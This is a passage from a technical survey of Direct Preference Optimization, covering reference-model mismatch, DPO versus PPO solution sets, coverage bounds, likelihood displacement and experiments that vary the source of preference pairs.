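| Before training | 1:1 | 1:4 |
| Exact fit, $\beta = 1$ | 3:1 | 3:4 |
| Exact fit, $\beta = 0.1$ | 59,049:1 | about 14,762:1 |

At $\beta = 1$ the new model still writes B more often than A, although the judge prefers A three times in four. DPO is working as designed, because its objective trades reward against distance from the reference, and at this $\beta$ the reference outweighs the reward. The new model writes A more often once $\beta$ falls below about 0.79. At $\beta = 0.1$ the data far outweigh the reference, and both models write A almost every time they choose between the two.

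Reference models often give the rejected response the higher probability. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, measured this on UltraFeedback with three reference models built on Llama-3-8B. Even the best of them, a model already trained with SimPO, favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. Length probably explains some of this, since chosen responses tend to be longer and longer responses have lower total probabilities. On another dataset, Chen and colleagues found that four public preference-tuned models ranked 40–42% of pairs correctly by total probability, and 53–54% after correcting for length.

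The example has a bigger problem than the order of A and B. The new reference gives the two of them only 5% of its probability, and the other 95% goes to responses that the pairs don't contain. Call all of these C. An exact fit at $\beta = 1$ requires odds of 3:4, and each of these policies has them:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Policy 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
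| Policy 3 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.993 |

All three policies have exactly the same DPO loss. Under the original reward objective, which of them is best depends on the reward of C. If C were as good as B, the optimal policy would be close to the first. But the dataset has no comparisons involving C, and lowering $\beta$ doesn't add any. The dataset therefore leaves most of the new model's output undetermined, whereas it left almost nothing undetermined for the original model if that model's reference gave A and B probability one half each.

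### Xu and colleagues' theorem

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares the policies that DPO and PPO can produce from the same preference dataset and reference policy. Let $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ be the set of policies obtained by fitting a reward model to the data and then optimising the objective exactly with PPO. This set can contain many policies, because many reward models may fit the data equally well. Let $\Pi_{\text{DPO}}$ be the set of policies that minimise the DPO loss. Theorem 4.1 states that $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ is a proper subset of $\Pi_{\text{DPO}}$, so DPO can produce every policy that PPO can, as well as some that PPO cannot.

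The first half of the proof follows from the derivation above. The DPO loss is the reward-fitting loss with $\beta\Delta$ in place of the reward, so the two have the same minimum. PPO's solution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, also reaches that minimum because its $\beta\Delta$ equals $r$ minus a constant.

For the second half, they give a counterexample with no prompt and three possible actions. The dataset contains one pair, in which $y_1$ was preferred to $y_2$.

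| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One minimiser of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is zero when $b = 0$, for any positive $a$. A policy that gives 10% of its probability to $y_1$ and 90% to $y_3$, which no judge has seen, therefore has the same loss as one that always answers $y_1$. PPO can't produce that policy, because the reference gives $y_3$ zero probability and PPO's solution multiplies the reference's probabilities.

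The example depends heavily on the reference giving $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero, which language models never do because they compute probabilities with a softmax. If the reference gave $y_3$ a probability of 0.001, a reward model that scored $y_3$ very highly would fit the single pair just as well, and PPO would then move to $y_3$ too. More generally, when the reference gives every response some probability, any minimiser of the DPO loss corresponds to a reward function that fits the data equally well, and PPO on that reward returns the same policy, so the sets of DPO and PPO solutions coincide. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, raise the separate objections that the example lets the implicit reward be arbitrarily wrong and that it assumes a judge who always prefers $y_1$, which requires an infinite reward gap.

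PPO and DPO still differ in where they apply their penalties. PPO samples from the model being trained and penalises drift on those samples. DPO evaluates log-probabilities only on the responses in the dataset. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *C2-DPO* that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that applies the KL penalty only to those responses. So the loss gives no direct protection against drift on other responses.

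### One label per pair

An infinite reward gap is an unrealistic description of a judge's preferences, but preference datasets commonly imply one. Learning that A beats B 75% of the time takes many verdicts on the same pair, and Chen and colleagues note that most datasets use a single rater or release only the majority's choice. A pair with one label has a recorded frequency of 100%, which corresponds to an infinite gap.

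In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for every response. For every positive $\beta$, the loss then keeps falling as the odds of chosen to rejected go to infinity. A policy is a minimiser if it gives the rejected responses no probability and each chosen response some, however little, so it can put nearly all its probability on text outside the dataset. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches this end point, but doesn't move it.

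A single label in favour of A sends both references above to infinite odds, so the difference between 1:1 and 1:4 disappears. In this setting the reference keeps its influence only because training stops early. That helps explain why Asadi and colleagues, who ran DPO from a Zephyr-7B checkpoint on UltraFeedback, found that larger values of $\beta$ kept the model closer to its reference, even on its own samples. They suggest that training does little to push probability towards text very unlike the dataset.

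### Whether training reaches the bad minimisers

A loss can have a minimiser that no training run reaches. DPO starts from the reference policy and moves in small steps, so the starting point and the architecture determine which of several policies with equal loss it reaches.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive how one pass of DPO changes each response's probability, assuming that an update to one response's score barely affects the others. The change is proportional to the response's current probability. They use this to argue that DPO performs poorly under distribution shift, but the result also counts against Xu and colleagues' counterexample. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so training from the reference model in that counterexample would approach PPO's solution and keep $y_3$ at zero.

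The same assumption settles the fate of C in the two-reference example. If A, B and C each have their own adjustable score, every step raises A's score as much as it lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. Starting from the new reference, an exact fit gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reference | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.950 |
| After training, $\beta = 1$ | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.959 |
| After training, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.72 | 0.00005 | 0.28 |

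With $\beta = 1$, C gains a little probability because B loses more than A gains. With $\beta = 0.1$, A ends up with most of the probability. The model does not collapse onto unseen text in either case.

Real networks don't have a separate score for each response, and an update on one piece of text changes the probabilities of many others. Xu and colleagues tested this on small networks, using eight prompts, eight responses and only some of the possible pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response that the pairs didn't cover from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probabilities of such responses low. The drift therefore does occur in a toy setting, though the probability stayed well below 0.9.

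Actual runs also tend to stop well before an exact fit. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and found that, at the lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. They prove that DPO corrects such a pair only once its loss falls to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$, where $c$ is the rejected response's lead in log-probability under the reference. At $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 10 requires a loss of 0.31, down from 0.69 at the start, and a lead of 50 requires 0.007. Yuan and colleagues add that the gradient for such a pair fades once the model improves on its reference, even if the model still ranks the pair wrongly.

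A rerun can therefore miss the theoretical optimum by changing the model too much on responses that the pairs don't constrain, or too little on pairs that the new reference model ranks badly.

### Coverage for offline and online methods

Song and colleagues measure coverage by the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$, which is large when a policy often writes something that the data-generating model rarely wrote. They compare two conditions:

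- Global coverage requires the ratio to stay below a constant $C$ for every policy and every response.
- Local coverage requires this only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

Their theorems assume $\mu$ is the reference. Suppose DPO's implicit reward has an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the reference's own responses. Under global coverage, the trained policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Without global coverage, some policy with equally accurate implicit rewards has an objective value of minus infinity. Local coverage is enough for methods that fit a bounded reward model and then optimise it on fresh samples, as PPO does. A bound of $R'$ on the learned reward keeps the optimised policy within a divergence of $2R'/\beta$ from the reference, so responses outside that region don't matter.

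The bad DPO policy arises when a small error in the implicit rewards moves probability to a response the reference policy doesn't cover. Suppose the reference covers $y_1$ and $y_2$ but not $y_3$, and the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both too low by 0.01. At $\beta = 0.1$, their probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-0.1}$, and the missing 9.5% goes to $y_3$. Because the reference gives $y_3$ zero probability, the KL penalty is infinite. If it gave $y_3$ a probability of one in a billion, the penalty would lower the objective by less than 0.2. The shift in probability is a more serious concern than the infinite penalty, because $y_3$ could be a terrible response. Gopalan and colleagues doubt that DPO would ever output the policy in this construction.

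These bounds are too large to be numerically useful for language models. A 50-token response can easily have a log-probability of −60 under the reference, and a policy that always wrote it would have a ratio of about $10^{26}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that even the local constant can be exponentially large. The bounds are more useful for comparing the methods, and that comparison has some experimental support. When Song and colleagues trained a Pythia 1.4B model with DPO on Reddit summaries, it ended at a divergence of 45 from its reference. Adding a KL penalty on the model's own samples cut this to 27 and raised its GPT-4 win rate from 42% to 46%.

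In a rerun, $\mu$ and the reference can no longer be assumed to be the same. When the starting checkpoint writes the pairs, the ratio is exactly 1 for every response before training and grows only as training changes the model. In a rerun, the ratio can be very large before training begins. If the new checkpoint writes a response 95% of the time and the data-generating model wrote it 0.1% of the time, the ratio starts at 950. Local coverage around the new reference is then no longer a mild condition.

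Switching to PPO solves only part of this problem. Sampling from the model keeps it near the new reference, but a reward model trained on the old pairs still has to score responses unlike those in its training data. Only labelling the new checkpoint's responses fixes this, and doing so changes $\mu$.

### When the model cannot fit every preference

The analysis so far has assumed that the model can represent any policy. Gopalan and colleagues drop that assumption, and the counts $n(y,y')$ then determine which preferences the model gets wrong.

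Their example has three responses with rewards of 2 (best), 1 (middle) and 0 (worst). The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The trained policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities for middle, best and worst are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can raise the probability of the middle response only by lowering that of the best. If most of the comparisons are between middle and worst, DPO increases $\theta$ to favour the middle response, which makes the best response less likely. Average reward then falls below its starting value, even with unlimited, accurately labelled data.

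The table shows this example with $\beta = 1$ for two data-generating models. The first generates all three responses equally often, while the second generates the middle and worst responses 49% of the time each and the best one 2% of the time.

| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| One parameter, pairs from the even model | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
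| One parameter, pairs from the skewed model | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Fully flexible, pairs from either model | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.58 |

The second and third rows use the same judge, reference, loss and trained model. They differ only in which model generated the data, and this determines whether training helps or harms. The outcome does not depend on the dataset if the model is fully flexible, or if a two-stage method first learns the rewards exactly and then optimises the one-parameter policy. The two-stage method reaches an average reward of about 1.42 with either dataset.

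In this example, the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, so Song and colleagues' coverage constant is only 3, but DPO still fails. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage isn't sufficient. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the implicit reward has a small error. The model in this example is too rigid to meet that assumption.

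Fresh sampling isn't a guaranteed remedy either. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that two-stage training does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes strictly better, when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the optimum. In some cases the gap remains even if DPO draws new pairs from the current model with a sampler designed for the purpose. If the reward model is the limited one instead, DPO has the advantage.

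Whether large language models are flexible in the relevant sense depends on what their parameter count is compared with. Fisch and colleagues point out that models have billions of parameters and far fewer preference pairs to fit, so a model can fit its whole dataset. Gopalan and colleagues point out that possible responses vastly outnumber parameters, so no model can represent every reward function. Both are right, since a model may fit the released pairs almost perfectly and still have little freedom in how fitting them affects everything else it writes.

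Sharing parameters across responses can also help. Song and colleagues construct a case in which responses share linear features and DPO correctly raises the probability of the best response, even though no pair includes it. If every response had its own parameter, the same data could instead raise the probability of a worse response. Shared parameters are presumably why DPO on a few hundred thousand pairs improves answers to new prompts at all.

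### Predictions for a rerun

For responses that the pairs cover well, the choice of base should matter less as $\beta$ falls and training goes on longer. After a short run with a large $\beta$, each base should keep much of its own ranking of responses. Problems should be most common on prompts where the new checkpoint mostly writes kinds of response that the pairs don't contain. A group can look for such prompts by sampling from its checkpoint and comparing the samples with the dataset. The coverage ratio is harder to get because it requires the data-generating model's probabilities, which outsiders can't compute for a pool that includes GPT-4.

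The theory doesn't predict that a checkpoint's own pairs will be better than another model's. A checkpoint that rarely writes the best kind of response will produce few comparisons that include it, much like the skewed model in the table. Pairs from a stronger or more varied set of models could supply those comparisons, but they would cover less of the checkpoint's usual output. Swapping in another model's pairs could therefore help or hurt, depending on which effect is larger, so neither result would be strong evidence for the theory.

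None of these results predicts the size of the effect in win-rate points. That size depends on how a particular network generalises a preference from one response to another, how rigid it is in practice, and where training stops. Xu and colleagues therefore went on to vary the starting checkpoint on real safety data. An experiment that isolates the effect of the data-generating model has to change only the responses in the pairs and keep the checkpoint, prompts and judge fixed.

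## How pairs from another model move a model's probabilities

A group planning a rerun can measure how probable the released responses are under its own checkpoint, even without the models that wrote them. This matters because DPO can have unexpected effects when it lowers the probability of a response the model was already very unlikely to write. But the chosen response can also lose probability during training when the model wrote both responses itself, so a drop doesn't prove mismatch.

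### The consistency weight

The total log-probability of a response is a poor guide to mismatch, since every extra token lowers it. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, average over the response's $|y|$ tokens instead:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues designed it to reweight pairs during training, but it also works as a measurement.

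The plain version gives a checkpoint's own responses very different weights, because models are more confident on some prompts than on others. Zhou and colleagues saw this in samples from a Mistral SFT checkpoint. Their preferred fix divides each token's probability by $\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2$, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This sum is the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that point, so a ratio of 1 means the token is as probable as a sampled token would be on average.

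Here is a three-token response, with made-up numbers and only three possible tokens at each position:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the three options | 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 |
| Probability of the token in the response | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Average probability of a sampled token | 0.574 | 0.420 | 0.817 |
| Ratio | 1.22 | 1.19 | 0.024 |

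The plain weight is the cube root of 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.02, or 0.19. The adjusted weight is the cube root of the product of the ratios, or 0.33. If the third token had been the one with probability 0.90, the plain weight would have been 0.68 and the adjusted weight 1.17.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the adjusted weight in *InCo-DPO* and report that it is usually above 0.9 for on-policy text and below 0.6 for off-policy text. These thresholds don't apply to the plain weight, which can be well below 0.9 even for the model's own text. Over 200 tokens, with the same denominators, a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 in the adjusted weight corresponds to a drop of 81 in log-probability.

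Averaging can hide a very improbable token. If one token in a 50-token response is as improbable as the third one above and all the others have a ratio of 1, the adjusted weight is still 0.93. A low weight also doesn't mean that a pair is bad for training, because the weight measures only distance. Wang and colleagues found that a lightly trained Mistral checkpoint gained more from a stronger model's pairs than from its own.

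### One step against an unlikely token

DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The lowering has side effects, which are easiest to see with a single token:

1. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible token. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1.
2. A gradient step of size 1 against token $k$ lowers its logit by $1 - p_k$, where $p_k$ is its current probability.
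3. The same step raises every other token's logit by that token's own probability, so the likeliest token gets the largest increase.
4. The softmax rescales the result. A token whose logit rose only a little can lose probability, although the step wasn't aimed at it.

With starting probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, the outcome depends heavily on which token the step is against:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
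|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| After a step against token 3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| After a step against token 1 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.011 |

Token 3 had almost no probability to lose, yet token 1 gained 0.08, nearly all of it from token 2. The step against token 1 raised the probability of both alternatives, as one would hope.

For small steps there is a simple rule. A step against token $k$ lowers the probability of another token $j$ when

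$$p_j < \sum_v p_v^2 - p_k$$

The sum of squares is the same quantity that adjusts the consistency weight. If the rejected token is at least as probable as a typical sample from the model, the right-hand side is zero or negative and no other token loses probability. If the rejected token is much less probable, all but the most probable tokens tend to lose probability.

This is only half of a DPO update. If token 2 is the chosen response and token 3 the rejected one, the two halves cancel on token 1's logit, as they did for response C in the two-reference example. A unit step gives 0.47, 0.53 and 0.002, so the chosen token gains after all. For the chosen response to lose probability, something has to prevent this cancellation, and in a real model two things do:

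- After the first token at which the responses differ, the model predicts from different preceding text. The two halves of the update then act on different distributions, and a very unlikely rejected response can do the damage in the table.
- Shared parameters tie the logits together, so an update that separates two similar responses can lower both.

Only the first of these depends directly on how unlikely the model finds the rejected response, and so on who wrote it.

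### Learning dynamics and the squeezing effect

By 2024 several groups had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as training reduces the loss. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities.

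Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explained it by following what one update on a training pair does to the model's predictions on any other text. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the change in log-probabilities is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi \approx -\eta\, A\,\big(K^{+}G^{+} - K^{-}G^{-}\big)$$

The plus and minus signs mark the chosen and rejected responses. $G$ is the loss gradient at the logits of the training response. $K$ measures how strongly an update on that response changes the logits of the other text, and is larger when the model treats the two texts as similar. $A$ accounts for the softmax by converting changes in logits into changes in log-probability.

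They call the result of the $G^-$ term the squeezing effect. For a single token and a negative gradient alone, they prove that the rejected token loses probability and the most likely other token gains it. They also find that squeezing tends to be worse when the rejected response is less probable and when the model's distribution is more concentrated on a few tokens. Two checkpoints that give a rejected response the same probability could therefore still change differently when trained on it, if one has a more concentrated distribution.

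To test this on language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. They tracked the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of each, and other kinds of text, and none of these gained probability during DPO. Probability instead became concentrated on the tokens that were already most likely. At each position in the chosen response, they took the token with the highest probability at that point in training, and the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. This concentration could help explain why some preference-trained models repeat phrases.

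Eight epochs is long for DPO, as published recipes often stop after one or two. The pairs were off-policy throughout, so the explanation of why on-policy pairs work better is inferred from the analysis rather than from a comparison with on-policy pairs.

The authors tested the role of the rejected response's probability more directly by fine-tuning a model on both responses before DPO, so that the rejected one was no longer unlikely when DPO began. Other responses then lost probability more slowly. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on chosen responses, but after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers 69% of the time and Claude preferred them 60% of the time.

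Later work only partly confirms this. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) repeated the extra fine-tuning on Pythia-410M with HH-RLHF. The chosen response's log-probability still fell by 12.2, compared with 11.9 under ordinary DPO, but the fall for unrelated responses shrank from 27.6 to 20.3. Making the rejected response more likely at the start therefore seems to reduce the harm to unrelated responses without necessarily protecting the chosen one.

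### The 3D-Properties study

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) compared on-policy and off-policy responses in *3D-Properties*. The three Ds in the title are a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, degradation of training into only suppressing those responses, and dispersion of probability onto responses outside the dataset.

Their toy model is a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four of the responses serve as chosen, four as rejected, and two never appear in the pairs. A starting probability of 0.12 stands for an on-policy response and 0.02 for an off-policy one, which gives four scenarios:

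1. Both responses are on-policy.
2. The chosen response is off-policy and the rejected one on-policy.
3. The chosen response is on-policy and the rejected one off-policy.
4. Both responses are off-policy.

Scenario 1 did best. The probability of the best response peaked at about 0.6, and little probability moved to the unseen responses. The paper argues that an on-policy rejected response starts with a higher probability, so it takes longer to fall to the range where its gradient causes problems.

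The design also changes how much probability the two unseen responses start with. They have 4% when the eight responses in the dataset have 0.12 each, and 84% when the eight have 0.02 each. Scenario 4 therefore starts with most of the model's output outside the dataset. This is realistic for a rerun with poor coverage, but we can't tell from the toy whether the unlikely rejected responses or the large probability on unseen responses caused the worse result.

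The mathematical argument is weaker than the toy example. Yan and colleagues show that as the rejected response's probability, $\pi^-$, approaches zero, the loss gradient with respect to $\pi^-$ grows without limit, while the gradient for the chosen response vanishes. But this contrast depends on taking gradients with respect to probability, since the two gradients are always equal and opposite with respect to log-probability. In their appendix, Yan and colleagues also find that the gradients on individual tokens are of similar size for both responses.

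For language models, the team used two Baichuan2 models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, and MATH, a dataset of competition problems. To make on-policy pairs, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight sampled answers. In the off-policy pairs, the chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions and the rejected ones came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4 also marked the test answers. The table gives the share of answers with full marks and the change in the chosen response's average log-probability per token.

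| | Full marks, 13B | Full marks, 33B | Change in chosen, 13B | Change in chosen, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 6.0% | 25.7% | | |
| 1. Both on-policy | 7.9% | 29.9% | −0.050 | −0.003 |
| 2. Chosen off-policy | 4.8% | 29.2% | +0.051 | +0.158 |
| 3. Rejected off-policy | 4.3% | 28.2% | +0.068 | +0.002 |
| 4. Both off-policy | 3.2% | 28.6% | +0.085 | +0.057 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that any off-policy data weakens DPO. The 13B results fit that conclusion, since only Scenario 1 improved on the starting checkpoint. The 33B results don't fit it well, because all four scenarios beat the checkpoint and their scores were less than two points apart. The test has 2,000 problems, so the sampling error on each score is about one point. If answers with four marks out of five also count, Scenario 4 comes first, at 38.1% to Scenario 1's 37.5%. On a second test, SuperCLUE-Math, Scenarios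 1 and 4 tied at 80.2%, while the two mixed scenarios fell below the starting checkpoint.

The 13B result is clearer, but the 33B model wrote the "on-policy" responses for both models because the 13B model couldn't produce enough good answers. Yan and colleagues argue that the two models' outputs should be distributed alike because they had the same pretraining and SFT data. After conversion to plain consistency weights, however, the chosen responses in Scenario 1 score about 0.70 under the 33B model and 0.40 under the 13B model. Some of that gap may only reflect the smaller model's lower confidence, and the dataset's solutions score lower still, at about 0.17 to 0.19. The 13B experiment therefore compares pairs from a closely related model with pairs from more distant sources, which is useful evidence about reruns but doesn't test on-policy data.

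The last two columns fit the theory least well. The chosen responses lost probability only in Scenario 1, which had the best full-mark scores. The rejected responses did lose probability most slowly there, as the authors predicted, by 0.06 per token on the 13B model against 0.12 to 0.31 elsewhere. But if mismatch were the main cause of likelihood displacement, we would expect displacement in Scenario 4 and not in Scenario 1.

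### Displacement with the model's own pairs

Razin and colleagues propose a different cause, the similarity of the two responses. They began with a simple case in which DPO trains on a single prompt and each response is one token long. They fine-tuned three models to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO and recorded the largest drop in that answer's probability, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred | Some tokens that gained |
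|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, in lower case |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No |

The models already gave the preferred answers high probability, so training on text the model would never write doesn't explain this. The rejected tokens must have been unlikely, at least where the preferred token started at 0.98 or 0.99, but that can't explain it either. Both tokens follow the same prompt, so if the logits were independent, the two halves of the update would cancel for every other token's logit, and the preferred token would gain probability.

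This happens because of how the model computes logits. Each token has a vector, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of that vector with a hidden vector summarising the text so far. Suppose the vectors have only one dimension, running from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To prefer "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden vector in the direction of their difference, which is +0.5. A step of that size changes the logits by −0.75 for "Never", −0.5 for "No" and +0.5 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains the most.

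For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden vectors. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the vectors over all positions in the chosen and rejected responses. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. To test this, UltraFeedback pairs were ranked by CHES, and DPO was run separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. They gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups, even though the models being trained had not written those pairs either. Similarity measured by edit distance did not predict these changes.

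A pair's CHES score depends on the checkpoint as well as the text, so every released pair's score changes when the base model changes. Computing the scores takes one pass over the dataset. They tend to be higher when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, and Razin and colleagues filter with a length-normalised version.

Their most important experiment on mismatch used on-policy pairs. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to each unsafe prompt from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so a small reward model ranked them. DPO on these pairs should have made the models refuse more, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama.

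Training on the benchmark's off-policy "gold" pairs, which a varied set of other models had written and people had labelled, caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of on-policy pairs with the lowest CHES also prevented the drop, so the gold pairs were probably safe for a reason other than being off-policy. In both sets, the two responses in a pair presumably differ more clearly. Two responses from one model to the same prompt are often similar, which makes on-policy pairs more exposed to this problem. UltraFeedback pairs responses from different models, which may reduce it.

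### What later work confirms and disputes

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers from the current model and favours those that beat the group's average. Because the answers come from the current model, there is little mismatch, so if mismatch were necessary for displacement, GRPO should cause almost none. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each maths question, made one update, and measured the change in log-probability of the correct answers. Many correct answers gained very little, and some lost, particularly with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Removing the penalties on wrong answers made the gains much larger.

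The wrong answers to the affected questions were often nearly right, or right but in the wrong format, which supports the similarity explanation. Ren and Sutherland co-wrote the paper, and this finding qualifies their earlier emphasis on off-policy data. The paper defines the effect more loosely than Razin and colleagues do, because it counts small gains as well as losses. Despite the effect, negative gradients helped overall, since training without them lowered average performance by 1.3%.

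*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) connects the two explanations. Its case studies of a model trained to use a search tool include two wrong attempts that the model wrote itself. One closely resembles a correct attempt, and the other begins with very improbable text and drifts into nonsense. Sampling from the current model therefore doesn't exclude very unlikely rejected responses, though it makes them rarer.

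A third possible cause is the loss itself. Asadi and colleagues study the objective they derived for DPO, in which the drift penalty covers only responses in the dataset. For one response with probability $p$ and reference probability $q$, the penalty contributes $-\beta p \log(p/q)$ to the objective. This term is largest at $p = q/e$, so it slightly raises the objective when the response falls to about 37% of its reference probability. They prove that the optimal policy lowers the probability of any response in the dataset at least that far if some response outside the dataset has an equal or higher reward. The proof applies to both chosen and rejected responses, regardless of their source, but it covers only the optimal policy.

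Studies also disagree about whether one pair is enough to cause displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one step on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, with almost no effect on unrelated text. It suggests that displacement may come from interference between many pairs. This conflicts with the single-prompt results above, although those record the largest fall over a whole run, not the effect of one step.

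Papers from 2026 treat displacement as an established tendency of DPO but disagree about its cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute displacement to similar responses but measure similarity in different ways. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses "squeezing" and "displacement" for the same effect and traces it to negative gradients, which make errors grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the penalty on rejected tokens whose suppression appears to interfere with preferred behaviour, which fits the similarity account better.

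The best recent support for the role of unlikely rejected responses comes from Mouiche and Bahi, whose method shrinks the rejected response's term in the loss once its plain consistency weight falls below about 0.1. The term keeps 99% of its size at a weight of 0.2, but only 8% at 0.05. On Pythia-410M, the chosen response gained 1.2 instead of losing 11.9, although the gap between chosen and rejected grew by only 8.5 instead of 14.5. The method also keeps the gradient on the chosen response strong for longer, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of unlikely rejected responses. Cal-DPO, a variant that limits the growth of the gap regardless of how probable the rejected response is, did almost as well, with a gain of 1.0.

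The gate depends on the model's current probabilities, and DPO lowers the rejected response's probability regardless of its source. A long enough run can therefore make even an on-policy rejected response improbable enough for severe squeezing. Mismatch mainly determines how close the response is to that point when training starts.

Mismatch is neither necessary nor sufficient for displacement. Displacement occurred with on-policy pairs in the refusal experiment, but not with the off-policy pairs in the low-CHES groups from UltraFeedback. It is harder to tell how much mismatch adds, because Yan and colleagues varied who wrote the responses without controlling for similarity, while Razin and colleagues' ranking test varied similarity within a fixed dataset. Separating the two effects would require comparing pairs from the checkpoint with pairs from another model that have matched CHES scores.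 Until then, researchers who see chosen log-probabilities fall in a rerun could run the same training on the new checkpoint's own pairs before attributing the drop to the old pairs.

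## Experiments that change who wrote the pairs

Like Yan and colleagues in their maths experiment, several other groups have trained the same checkpoint on pairs from different sources. Something else nearly always changes with the source, such as the judge, the number of samples per prompt or the quality of the responses. Any of these changes can produce a gap that looks like off-policy mismatch.

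### An early comparison on Reddit summaries

The SLiC-HF paper made this comparison in 2023. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large (770 million parameters) on human-written summaries and applied their loss in two ways. The "direct" run used OpenAI's released human-labelled comparisons. In the "sample-rank" runs, the fine-tuned model generated eight summaries of each post, and an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on the same human comparisons labelled them. This labeller was either a reward model, which scores one summary at a time, or a ranking model, which compares two. The ranking model also produced the final score, the share of posts on which it ranked the trained model's summary above the Reddit user's own.

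| Training pairs | Labeller | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | | 44.96% | 23.6 |
| OpenAI's comparisons | People | 82.92% | 41.0 |
| Own samples | Reward model | 82.42% | 38.4 |
| Own samples | Ranking model | 86.21% | 38.0 |

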